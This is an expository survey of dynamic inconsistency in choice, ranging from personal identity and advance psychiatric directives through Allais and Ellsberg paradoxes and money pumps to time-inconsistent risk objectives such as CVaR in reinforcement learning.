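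Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally you can release someone from a promise they made to you. But Parfit held that what matters in personal identity is psychological connection, such as shared memories and character, which comes in degrees. If the connection is weak enough, the middle-aged husband is in effect a different person from the young man his wife made the promise to, so he can't release her from it.

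Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that if the two men are different selves, the young one had no right to give away the older one's inheritance. The wife has also had about twenty years to become a new self, who never promised anything. Beck argues that she is now a widow, since her marriage vows were to a self who no longer exists, and so has no say over the document. For Parfit's argument to work, the husband must have changed enough to lose his power over the promise, but not so much that his younger self loses power over the estate. Parfit gives no reason why the change should have the first effect but not the second.

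We may also approve of the wife partly because we approve of land reform. Suppose a young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give anything to the peasants, and he becomes a socialist at fifty. The promise has the same form, but few people would want her to keep it.

### Decisions that change the person who makes them

The Russian's ideals would have faded whatever he signed. In other cases the choice itself causes the change. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She defines a big decision as one that you make knowingly, can't undo, expect to transform you, and keep comparing with the alternative you rejected. She had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He had a child, became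 boring just as he had feared, and was happy. She asks who can judge whether he chose rightly, since he would answer differently before and after having the child.

L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are transformative in two ways. They teach you what something is like when you could not have learned it otherwise, and they change what you care about. Expected utility theory requires a value for each outcome. If the value of having a child depends on what it would be like for you, and you can only find that out by having one, you cannot assign that value before you choose. Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* concludes that a choice based on imagining life as a parent is not rational, whether or not you decide to have a child. Her alternative, as Bykvist (2015) describes it in his review of *Transformative Experience*, is to ask whether you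 value discovering what the new life is like, even if it turns out badly.

Several philosophers think you can know more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that people learn a good deal about parenthood by looking after a much younger sibling. Paul answers that, for such people, becoming a parent may not be transformative. This protects Paul's claim, but the more people have had relevant experience, the fewer it applies to.

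In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that you can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Suppose half the parents you ask rate their lives at 12 and half at 2, and you rate your life without children at 6. The parents' average is 7, so you have a reason to have a child. Sarah Moss sees a difficulty with such averages. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous but only a tenth of those who refused an epidural do, a woman can't rely on the figure for all mothers unless she knows she isn't among those who refuse one.

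Even so, poor evidence about your chances is an ordinary problem, and people often make reasonable decisions despite it. The harder problem is that the parents who gave those ratings had already acquired a parent's values. If the man who feared becoming boring had asked his friends with children, they would have judged parenthood by those values and told him it was lovely.

### Averaging over selves

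Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. In his view, the present self acts for all of them. It uses its own beliefs, because later selves' beliefs can differ only through evidence it doesn't yet have. But it uses a weighted average of all the selves' utilities.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values independence, and police work would offer little of it, but she knows that people tend to adopt the values of their workplace. He gives her the following utilities for each career.

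| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self in that career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, the police average 7.3 and conservation 6, so she should join the police. If her future self has weight *w*, the police are worth 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w* = 2 + 16*w*, which exceeds 6 when *w* is above one quarter. Pettigrew's rule also covers uncertainty about how she will change. If there is an even chance that her values stay the same, the police are worth 10 on average to her future self, and *w* has to exceed one half for the police to be the better choice.

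Giving every self equal weight can lead to appalling choices. If the row for the police stood instead for coming to love an oppressive regime, and the row for conservation for a campaign that makes it slightly less oppressive, loving the regime would score higher. Pettigrew therefore gives more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one through shared memories and especially shared values, so he thinks Fernando should probably sign.

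Pettigrew also gives weight to past values, which many philosophers think should count for nothing. In his example, Blandine practised for years to be a musician and studied hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music. She has a place to study physics only because of those years of work. Pettigrew argues that when friends invite her to join a band, she may reasonably let her former ambition count for something.

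All of these weights are open to objection. Weighting selves by similarity discounts better selves as well as worse ones, so a cruel man who expects to become kind would largely ignore his kind future self's wishes. Pettigrew says we might give no weight to selves with impermissible values, but then a moral judgment, rather than the average, decides the case.

How similar each self is to the present self also changes over time. Suppose young Fernando values signing at 10 and not signing at 4, and retired Fernando values them the other way round. If each gives his own utilities a weight of 0.7 and the other's 0.3, young Fernando prefers signing by 8.2 to 5.8, and retired Fernando prefers not signing by the same margin, which is again dynamic inconsistency. They would agree if both gave young Fernando 0.6 and retired Fernando 0.4, but retired Fernando has no obvious reason to favour his younger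 self. Pettigrew accepts the inconsistency and argues that being open to exploitation by a series of offers does not make a person irrational.

The calculation also assumes that the 18 and the 2 are on the same scale. If police officers simply use bigger numbers, so that 18 on the future Aneri's scale is only 9 on her present one, the weight she needs to give her future values rises from one quarter to four sevenths. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to matching the scales. But Aneri has to choose a scale and a set of weights before she can use the average, and her future self might choose different ones.

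### Margo's sandwiches

Doctors can face this disagreement between a patient's earlier and present selves when the patient can no longer take part in it. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and read mysteries without seeming to follow them. Dworkin asks us to suppose that, before she became ill, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

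Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so the last one she formed still has authority. Her contentment doesn't overrule it, because she can no longer reconsider her earlier decision.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in a 1995 article that Margo's doctors should treat her. People who sign such documents often know little about what dementia is like, and may wrongly expect to be miserable. A competent patient who turned out to be enjoying life could revoke the document, but Margo no longer can. Many people also don't think of their lives as a story whose ending has to fit. Dresser adds that if dementia has made Margo a different person, as Parfit's view might imply, it isn't clear why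 the woman who signed should decide whether this one lives. Beck makes the same point about the Russian, where less is at stake.

Pettigrew's weights don't settle the question, because if they depend on closeness to the present self, they favour the document on the day Margo signs it and the antibiotics on the day she has pneumonia. Her doctors would first have to decide which day to calculate from. Dresser's argument about ignorance seems strongest against documents signed long before the person has any experience of the disease, and weaker if the person has nursed a parent through it. In a 1999 article, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska pointed out that some people with Alzheimer's still have convictions about what is worth doing, even after they have lost any view of their lives as a whole. For them Dworkin's argument fails on its own terms, since they can value something other than comfort.

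### Asking to be overruled

Severe bipolar disorder is different because episodes end. A person may refuse treatment while manic, then recover and be horrified that the refusal was respected. Some patients therefore want a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, in which they consent in advance to hospital admission and treatment that they expect to refuse. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that, unlike an ordinary advance directive, a self-binding directive can't be revoked by the patient during the kind of crisis it was written for.

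*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 respondents with a diagnosis whose answers were used, 77 percent thought a self-binding statement was a good idea and 10 percent did not. The paper also examined the reasons given by 565 of these respondents. Of the 463 who gave reasons in favour, 89 percent said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that giving staff permission to detain her "gives back the power to me".

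Only about 6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and the question opened with the statement that some people think such statements are a good idea, so the true level of support could be lower. Respondents were also presumably fairly well when they answered, so the survey mostly reflects the views people hold when well. But people return to those views after each episode and have to live with the results. A third of those who gave reasons had been detained at least once, so many of them knew what they were asking for.

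Among the 65 who gave reasons against, 40 percent thought their decisions when ill were still valid. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", wrote one. Another enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and said she behaved worst when depressed. She feared a psychiatrist would press her to agree to hospital admission for both mania and depression. If she still thinks well of her mania after it ends, it is not a lapse by the test of later regret, and a directive covering it would impose the psychiatrist's values on her.

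Timing is the main legal difficulty. Patients want a directive so that treatment can start early, but early in an episode they may still have decision-making capacity, the ability to understand and weigh the choice. Some writers have proposed that the directive should apply even then. Most of the survey's respondents seemed to assume that it would apply only once the patient had lost capacity, and only 12 of the 565 worried about ensuring this. Waiting until then is easier to defend because it overrules nobody who is able to decide, but treatment may start too late to prevent the harm. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects even this version because it wants to abolish involuntary treatment.

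### What the law allows

Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, and the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, which took effect in 2020, kept them. A patient draws one up with the clinician responsible for their care, and a judge must still authorise compulsory treatment. German law makes advance directives binding in psychiatry but does not explicitly provide for self-binding ones.

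In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets adults refuse a treatment in advance, and doctors must generally respect the refusal once the person has lost capacity. But if the person is detained under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can usually give psychiatric treatment anyway, except for non-emergency electroconvulsive therapy. Neither Act lets patients require doctors to treat them despite a later refusal.

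The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law on 18 December 2025, introduces advance choice documents, in which people record while they have capacity how they want to be treated. A section headed *Help and information for patients* requires the National Health Service in England to make arrangements to tell people about these documents and help them write one. Local health boards in Wales have a similar duty. According to NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, clinicians must "have regard" to the document and give a reason if they don't follow it. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) notes that a joint committee had recommended a right to make one, but Parliament did not create it.

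Someone with bipolar disorder could use an advance choice document to ask for admission at the first signs of mania. Her doctors would have to consider the request but would not have to follow it. If she then refused admission, they could detain her only if she met the ordinary legal criteria, so the document is a weaker commitment device than the Dutch one.

The new duties did not take effect when the Act became law. Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* does not list them among the provisions for February 2026, and the site's page on the *Commencement No. 1* regulations (2026) lists only two unrelated sections for April. *The Mental Health Act 2025*, by the law firm Hempsons, expected most of the remaining changes to take about two years, because the government has to write a new code of practice and staff need retraining. It also mentions a suggestion that full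 implementation could take ten years.

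## Do agents who violate expected utility undo their own plans?

A person whose values never change can still abandon a plan because of the way she weighs risks. The standard example is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. You first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. You then choose between a 10 percent chance of $5 million and an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reports that people most commonly take the sure million in the first choice and the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the second.

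No set of utilities can produce both answers. If you prefer the sure million to the mixture, then 0.11 times the utility of $1 million must exceed 0.10 times the utility of $5 million plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing. The second choice depends on the same comparison, so expected utility implies that you would also take the 11 percent chance of $1 million.

Wakker (1999), in *Justifying Bayesianism by Dynamic Decision Principles*, makes the structure easier to see with a pack of 89 red and 11 blue cards, from which one card is drawn. Whichever option you took, a red card pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. In both choices, a blue card gives you either $1 million or a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, depending on which option you took. The two choices therefore differ only in what a red card pays, and independence requires you to ignore that difference.

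### A plan that fails on a blue card

In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned the second choice into a sequence. Someone draws a card, and if it is red you get nothing. If it is blue, you choose between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, planning to gamble gives you a 10 percent chance of $5 million and planning to take the million gives you an 11 percent chance of $1 million, so you plan to gamble. But once a blue card comes up, you can have $1 million for certain, and you may well take it. If you do, you are dynamically inconsistent, because your plan already allowed for a blue card and you have learned nothing new about the gamble.

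Wakker gave 26 people, mostly econometricians, a version of the two choices with prizes of $10 million and $50 million. Eighteen preferred a sure $10 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $50 million, but also preferred a 10 percent chance of $50 million to an 11 percent chance of $10 million. He asked only about the single choices, so the answers show whose plans would conflict with their later preferences, but not whether those people would abandon their plans.

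### From consistent plans to expected utility

In 1988 Peter Hammond turned this conflict into an argument for expected utility. He assumed that an agent's choices depend only on the consequences it can bring about, however the decision tree is arranged, and that it behaves the same way in part of a tree as it would if that part were the entire problem. He proved that such an agent must satisfy independence. The philosopher Arthur Burks had made a similar argument in 1977. Wakker separates the argument into four steps, each linking two situations.

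| Situation | Reason to choose as in the row above |
|---|---|
| Someone offers you $1 million or a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million | |
| You get the same offer after a blue card, when a red one would have paid nothing | The red card can no longer happen |
| Before the draw, you commit yourself to what you will choose on a blue card | The best choice does not depend on when you think about it |
| Before the draw, you choose between two lotteries, each of which pays nothing on red | It is the same decision in a different diagram |
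| You choose between a 10 percent chance of $5 million and an 11 percent chance of $1 million | Multiplying the probabilities together changes nothing |

If all four reasons are good, your choices in the first and last rows must match, so anyone who takes the sure million in the first and the 10 percent chance in the last must reject at least one reason. Economists have rejected each of them. Naive and sophisticated planners both reject the one about timing, because they would commit to the gamble before the draw but take the million after it. Allais accepted that choices made before and after the draw could differ. Wakker cites two experiments from 1998 in which people violated the timing reason more often than the other three.

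Hammond's proof shows that the four reasons and Allais's preferences are jointly inconsistent, but it doesn't show which to give up. Supporters of expected utility need a further argument that giving up one of the reasons is worse than giving up the preferences.

### Paying not to be offered a million dollars

*Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example in which you pay to stop yourself from abandoning a plan. Suppose you hold the gamble in its two-stage form, so that a blue card gives you a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. A trader tells you that if the card is blue, he will offer you $1 million in exchange for the gamble. You know you would accept, so doing nothing amounts to holding an 11 percent chance of $1 million, which you like less than the original gamble. For $100, the trader will promise not to make the offer. You pay him, although you could have kept the gamble for free by turning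 down the million.

This pump works only if you would prefer the sure million once the card is blue. Someone could make Allais's two choices and still prefer to gamble at that point, so Gustafsson gives a second pump that relies only on the two choices. You hold a ticket that depends on a fair coin. On heads it becomes an 11 percent chance of $1 million, and on tails it becomes the mixture from Allais's first choice. The trader announces that after the toss you can pay him $200 to swap the result for a 10 percent chance of $5 million on heads, or for the sure million on tails.

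If your preferences are strong enough to be worth $200, you will swap either way. Your overall chances will then be 5 percent for $5 million, 50 percent for $1 million and 45 percent for nothing, minus $200. The ticket gives you the same chances without the swaps. Before the toss, the trader offers to call off the swaps for $100. You would rather lose $100 than $200, so you pay him and end up with the ticket you already had and $100 less. You knew every offer in advance, and you would prefer the smaller fee whatever your attitude to risk.

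Both pumps assume separability. A planner who can decide at the start to refuse every swap, and then refuse them, loses nothing.

### Risks you have already run

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that people who violate independence should not choose after a blue card as if the draw had never happened. If what a red card would have paid affected their choice before the draw, it can still affect it afterwards. Someone deciding whether to order dessert considers the dinner she has already eaten, and Machina thought of a risk already borne as consumed in much the same way. After a blue card, his agent still counts the 89 percent chance of nothing that it has just avoided. It compares a 10 percent chance of $5 million with an 11 percent chance of $1 million, as it did at the start, and it gambles. McClennen's resolute planner behaves the same way.

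Machina's best example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Her daughter wins the toss. If the past doesn't count, the mother again faces a choice between giving the treat to her daughter and tossing a coin, so she should toss again, and again after that. A sensible mother would instead give her daughter the treat, because her son has already had his chance.

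Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* defends such preferences by arguing that chances can be valuable in themselves. If a 50% chance of the treat is worth more than half as much to each child as the treat itself, tossing the coin is better than giving either child the treat. The son who lost a fair toss has also received a chance, which explains why his mother need not toss again.

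It is harder to see what the 89 red cards have given you. You avoided drawing one, and Wakker sums up the principle that they no longer matter as "Don't believe in ghosts". If you do count them, you might also have to count the chance that you would miss the flight to the casino, and every risk before that. Machina's rule is convincing in the mother's case because fairness gives us a reason to care about the earlier toss. When only money is at stake, the main reason to count the red cards is to avoid losing to the trader.

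### Weighing the worst case more heavily

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argues that expected utility leaves out how much it matters to you to do better than the worst outcome, which you can decide separately from how much you value each outcome and how likely it is. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive increase in utility from the better outcomes, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility.

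Suppose instead that *r*(*p*) = *p*² and that your utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The sure million is then worth 1 and the mixture 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. A 10 percent chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and an 11 percent chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121. These values give you Allais's preferences, and Buchak thinks a rational person can have them.

With these numbers you would carry out the plan to gamble on a blue card, because the gamble would then be worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65. But you would undo a different plan if a red card paid $1 million. Before the draw, you plan to take the million on a blue card too, to be certain of it. Once the card is blue, you compare 1 with 1.65 and gamble. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2010) gives an example of this kind, in which the agent uses the same squared probabilities.

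A sophisticated planner would expect to gamble and would value the situation at 0.9901, so she would pay, say, $1,000 to have the gamble removed. Whatever the card, she would end up with $999,000, when she could have had $1 million by turning down the gamble. In 2015 the philosopher R. A. Briggs raised this objection to Buchak's theory, pointing out that it can lead people to choose a strategy that turns out worse than another available one in every state of the world.

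A sophisticated planner who expects to watch a second episode also ends up with less than she could have had, and we don't usually conclude that her preferences are irrational. But her preferences change during the evening, whereas Buchak's agent uses the same utilities and the same *r* throughout, so a change of taste can't explain the loss. The agent's defenders can say that her caution is reasonable despite the loss, or they can let past risks count, as Machina does.

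### An urn with unknown proportions

Caution about unknown probabilities leads to a similar reversal. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win $100 on black or yellow than on red or yellow. These preferences violate independence too, because the two choices differ only in what a yellow ball pays.

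One model of such caution values each bet by its average payoff under the least favourable composition of the urn. A bet on red is worth $33, and a bet on black is worth nothing, since there may be no black balls. A bet on red or yellow is worth $33, since there may be no yellow balls. A bet on black or yellow is worth $67, because black and yellow balls always make up 60 of the 90.

Now suppose that a yellow ball pays $100 automatically, and that if the ball isn't yellow you will be told so and can then bet on red or black. You plan to bet on black, which guarantees an average of $67. Then you learn that the ball isn't yellow. Red is now worth at least $33, because its chance is one third even if the urn has 60 black balls, while black is worth nothing if the urn has no black balls. You judge each bet by its least favourable composition, so you switch to red. Black was attractive because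 any shortage of black balls meant more yellow ones, which also paid, but yellow is now ruled out.

### Four responses to the reversal

Siniscalchi's response is to plan around the switch. Suppose a third option pays $50 if the ball isn't yellow and $100 if it is. You would like to commit to black, but you know you will switch to red, which is worth only $33 to you now. So you take the third option, which guarantees $50. Siniscalchi shows that an observer can infer the expected switch from your preferences at the start, without treating you as a series of selves. If you prefer a forced bet on black to a free choice, and consider a free choice no better than a forced bet on red, you must expect to choose red. Someone who plans this way may also pay for commitment or refuse free information.

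In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restricted the sets of probabilities that an agent may hold. They called a set rectangular if any probability it allows for the first piece of news can be combined with any probability it allows for what follows. The urn's set is not rectangular, because once you know the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red is one third if the urn has no yellow balls and 1 if it has 60. To make the set rectangular, you have to allow mismatched combinations too, including no yellow balls with a certainty of red, which describes an urn with 90 red balls. A bet on black or yellow is then worth nothing in the worst case, so you prefer red or yellow from the start and never switch. But this consistency requires you to ignore the one thing you knew for certain, that exactly 30 balls are red. Rectangularity is easier to accept when you have no such knowledge linking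 the two stages.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, in articles from 2007 and 2009, instead change how the agent learns, so that its original plan stays optimal. In the urn example, you could respond to the news that the ball isn't yellow by considering only compositions with at least 30 black balls. Betting on black would then be worth at least $50 and betting on red still at least $33, so you would bet on black as planned. If yellow had paid nothing, you would have planned to bet on red and had no reason to rule out any compositions. Your beliefs about the urn after the same news therefore depend on what a yellow ball would have paid. As in Machina's solution, the past affects your choice, but here it does so by changing your beliefs.

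Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions whether there is any inconsistency to remove. His example is an investor in a company testing a drug. Like someone betting on the urn, she knows the chance of a regular result is one third but not the chances of a good or a bad one. A theorist assumes that the company will report only whether the result was bad, but she may think it could also report something else, or nothing. Her initial preference is then not a plan for one particular report, so she does not abandon a plan if she changes her mind after that report.

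Hill also proves that if the agent expects exactly the reports in the theorist's tree and is dynamically consistent in his sense, its probabilities must have the equivalent of Epstein and Schneider's rectangular form, which rules out Ellsberg's preferences. An agent with those preferences can therefore be consistent in Hill's sense only if it expects different reports. That is plausible for investors, who seldom know what they will be told. It is less plausible for someone who has read the rules of the urn game, knows exactly what she will hear, and still prefers to bet on black or yellow. Hill would infer that she is not using the announced tree, but it is at least as natural to infer that she is dynamically inconsistent.

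### Choosing a statistical rule before seeing the data

Statisticians face this problem whenever they choose a procedure before seeing the data. Classical hypothesis testing requires them to do so, but Wakker observes that many look at the data first anyway. He thinks this is because it seems pointless to let data they might have seen, but didn't, affect their conclusions.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, examine rules that limit the worst case. One of these, minimax regret, minimises the largest average loss you could suffer compared with knowing the truth. Suppose a standard treatment works half the time and a regulator can test a new drug on one patient. The minimax-regret rule is to approve the drug if that patient recovers and reject it otherwise. Its largest average loss is one sixteenth, which occurs if the drug's true success rate is 25 or 75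 percent.

The regulator may well want to break the rule when the patient recovers, since one recovery is little evidence. Lim and Park propose a test of whether to keep to it. Following a minimax rule means taking the same actions as a statistician who starts with the beliefs that make the problem hardest. Here, that statistician thinks the drug is equally likely to work 25 or 75 percent of the time, and a single recovery makes 75 percent three times as likely as 25. A regulator who thinks most new drugs are about as good as the old ones will find these beliefs implausible, and so has reason to doubt the rule.

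They also propose two classes of criteria under which the rule you choose beforehand stays optimal after any result. You need to say in advance how likely each result of the study is, but you don't need beliefs about everything that might have produced it. Once the data arrive, you can use a cautious method, such as considering the worst case within a confidence region. The criteria account for this later choice, as a sophisticated planner would, so they don't recommend a rule you will want to break. The disadvantage is that researchers often choose worst-case rules to avoid making forecasts.

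### Which kind of planner are people?

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 50 students at the University of York twelve decision trees, with prizes of up to £150, to find out how people deal with such conflicts. Someone might prefer £30 for certain to an 80 percent chance of £50, but prefer a 20 percent chance of £50 to a 25 percent chance of £30. In one of the trees, she chooses between a slightly improved version of the 25 percent chance of £30 and a 25 percent chance of reaching the choice between £30 and the gamble. Resolute and naive planners both choose the second option, intending to gamble. If they reach the later choice, the resolute planner gambles, but the naive planner takes the £30, so she ends up with a worse deal than the one she declined. A sophisticated planner takes the improved version.

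The students also bid in auctions for the right to play each tree, because choices alone are unreliable. Hey and Lotito note that people who answer the same question twice give different answers 25 to 35 percent of the time. Using both the bids and the choices, they classified most students as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few as sophisticated. Only the second choice distinguishes naive planners from resolute ones. The method can classify only people who violate expected utility, because the three ways of planning lead everyone else to the same choices.

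*Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* reports an experiment with unknown probabilities that sorted people into the same three types. For more than half of the participants, the experiment rejected the hypothesis that they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

### Traders who plan to cut their losses

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on abandoned risk plans, comparing what people planned to do after gains and losses with what they did. Its field data cover about 190,000 traders at an online broker that requires customers to set a loss limit and a gain limit for every purchase, at which they will sell. Most traders set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, for example accepting a 10 percent loss for the chance of a 20 percent gain. But after losses they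 moved the loss limit further away, and after gains they sold before reaching the gain limit. By the time they sold, the vast majority had a gain limit closer than their loss limit.

A trader may change her limits because she has learned something about the company. To rule this out, Heimer and colleagues ran experiments in which 2,621 people could accept or reject a series of fair bets, where earlier results do not help predict later ones. More than 80 percent planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains, and the average gain limit was more than three times the loss limit. But when participants could choose as they went along, they were more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

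They explain this with cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains and losses and give extra weight to small probabilities. Suppose you can bet $10 on a fair coin up to five times, and plan to stop at your first loss. You have an even chance of losing $10 and a 1-in-32 chance of winning $50, and on average you break even. The extra weight you give to the small chance of winning $50 makes this plan look better than a single toss. But if you win the first four, the last toss is just an even bet of $10, and you would rather keep what you have. If you lose the first, you are tempted to bet again to win back your $10.

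Some participants seem to have expected this, because more people accepted the first bet when they set binding limits than when they had no way to commit themselves. But people were just as likely to accept it when they could later ignore their limits, and most did ignore them. Most limits that brokers offer can also be changed later, so Heimer and colleagues suggest that these limits may attract people to risks they would otherwise have avoided.

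## How does reinforcement learning handle time-inconsistent objectives?

Computer programs that make a series of decisions can abandon their plans much as those traders did, depending on what their designers tell them to maximise. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers usually model its environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of each reward and next state.

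A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The standard objective is to maximise the expected total reward, discounting later rewards at a constant rate. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman pointed out that, for objectives like this, the remainder of an optimal policy is optimal from wherever it starts. Bellman's principle leads to an equation for *V*(*s*), the most an agent can expect from state *s* onward:

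*V*(*s*) = the maximum, over actions *a*, of *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × E[*V*(next state)].

Here *r* is the immediate reward, γ (gamma) is the discount factor and E is the expected value. The equation lets an agent work out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies to compare, but using the equation takes only 200 calculations. Most reinforcement learning algorithms depend on this equation.

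### Objectives that break Bellman's principle

*Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) lists several features that can make an objective time-inconsistent, including non-exponential discounting and a nonlinear function of an expected value.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of a time-inconsistent objective. An agent discounts a reward *t* steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + *t*). Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that has a reward of 30. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, while staying at home is worth 0, so the agent joins. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home.

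Mean-variance objectives have the second feature. They score a plan by its average outcome minus a multiple of the variance, which measures how widely outcomes spread around that average. Suppose the multiple is 0.045, and a fair coin either pays 10 or leads to a choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0. Before the toss, planning to gamble scores 6.66 and planning to take the 4 scores 6.60. After losing the toss, the gamble scores 3.88 and the sure 4 scores 4, so the agent takes the 4. The preference reverses because the gamble raises the average after a loss from 4 to 5, closer to the 10 from winning. This reduces the variance between winning and losing, which matters before the toss but not once the coin has landed.

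Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst half or the worst 5 percent. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe it as a gold standard in banking regulation and a common objective where mistakes could be disastrous, such as planning a surgical route to an organ. An agent that uses CVaR over the worst half of outcomes in the same coin problem also reverses its plan.

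| When the agent decides | Taking the 4 | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 4 | 5 |
| After losing the toss | 4 | 0 |

If the agent plans to gamble after losing the toss, it has a three in four chance of 10 and a one in four chance of 0. The worst half of these outcomes is split equally between 10 and 0, so it averages 5. Once the agent has lost the toss, it considers the worst half of the remaining outcomes, which is 0 if it gambles.

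A dynamic risk measure is a sequence of risk measures, one for each date, that each assess what is still to come. *Risk-Averse Optimal Path Problems for Markov Models* (Ruszczyński and Çavuş, 2011) gives a formal definition. The sequence is time-consistent if, whenever one plan will be at least as good as another at some later date, whatever happens in between, it is already at least as good now. CVaR recalculated at each date is not time-consistent. After the toss, taking the 4 is as good as gambling if the coin has paid and better if it has not, but before the toss, taking the 4 is worse.

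### Remembering the reward so far

One repair is to hold the agent to the plan that was best at the start. It relies on another way of writing CVaR. If *X* is the total reward and α is the fraction of outcomes that count, CVaR is

the maximum, over targets *z*, of *z* − (1/α) × E[the amount by which *X* falls short of *z*].

In the coin problem, α is one half. With a target of 10, gambling scores 10 − 2 × ¼ × 10 = 5 and taking the 4 scores 10 − 2 × ½ × 6 = 4. With a target of 4, gambling scores 2 and taking the 4 scores 4. The best combination is therefore a target of 10 and a plan to gamble. If the agent keeps that target after losing the toss, its expected shortfall is 5 from gambling and 6 from taking the 4, so it gambles as planned.

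The agent also has to know how much it has already earned. If it already had 6, taking the 4 would hit the target exactly, while the gamble would leave it 4 short half the time. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), proved that the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process once the state is extended to include this running total. Chávez and Li, in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), did the same for any objective that averages a function *f* of the total cost. They charge the agent *f*(*x* + *c*) − *f*(*x*) for a step that costs *c* when the cost so far is *x*. These charges add up to *f*(total) − *f*(0), so Bellman's equation applies to them. They also proved that the best policy needs no information about the past except the accumulated cost.

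The method works only if the agent never reconsiders its target. If it chose a new target after losing the toss, it would choose 4 and take the 4. The agent is a resolute planner whose plan is stored as a single number, and a designer can leave out any step that would recalculate that number. An agent able to rewrite its own program would have a reason to remove any such step before the toss.

This repair gives even a problem with a few states infinitely many, because the reward so far can take any value. Godbout and Durand report that researchers consider the method inefficient in practice. Chávez and Li's general bound on the number of samples needed to learn a good policy also rises with 1/α², where α is the fraction of worst outcomes the objective covers. By that bound, learning to limit the worst 1 percent of outcomes could take 2,500 times as many samples as learning to limit the worst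 half.

### Tracking the risk level

After losing the toss, the agent is in the worst half of outcomes. It could carry out its plan by considering all the remaining outcomes, because the gamble's average of 5 is better than 4. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that keeps track of the fraction of remaining outcomes to consider, called the risk level, instead of the reward so far. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can cover its possible values with a fine grid. Other researchers built on the algorithm, and some used it to plan the movements of automated vehicles.

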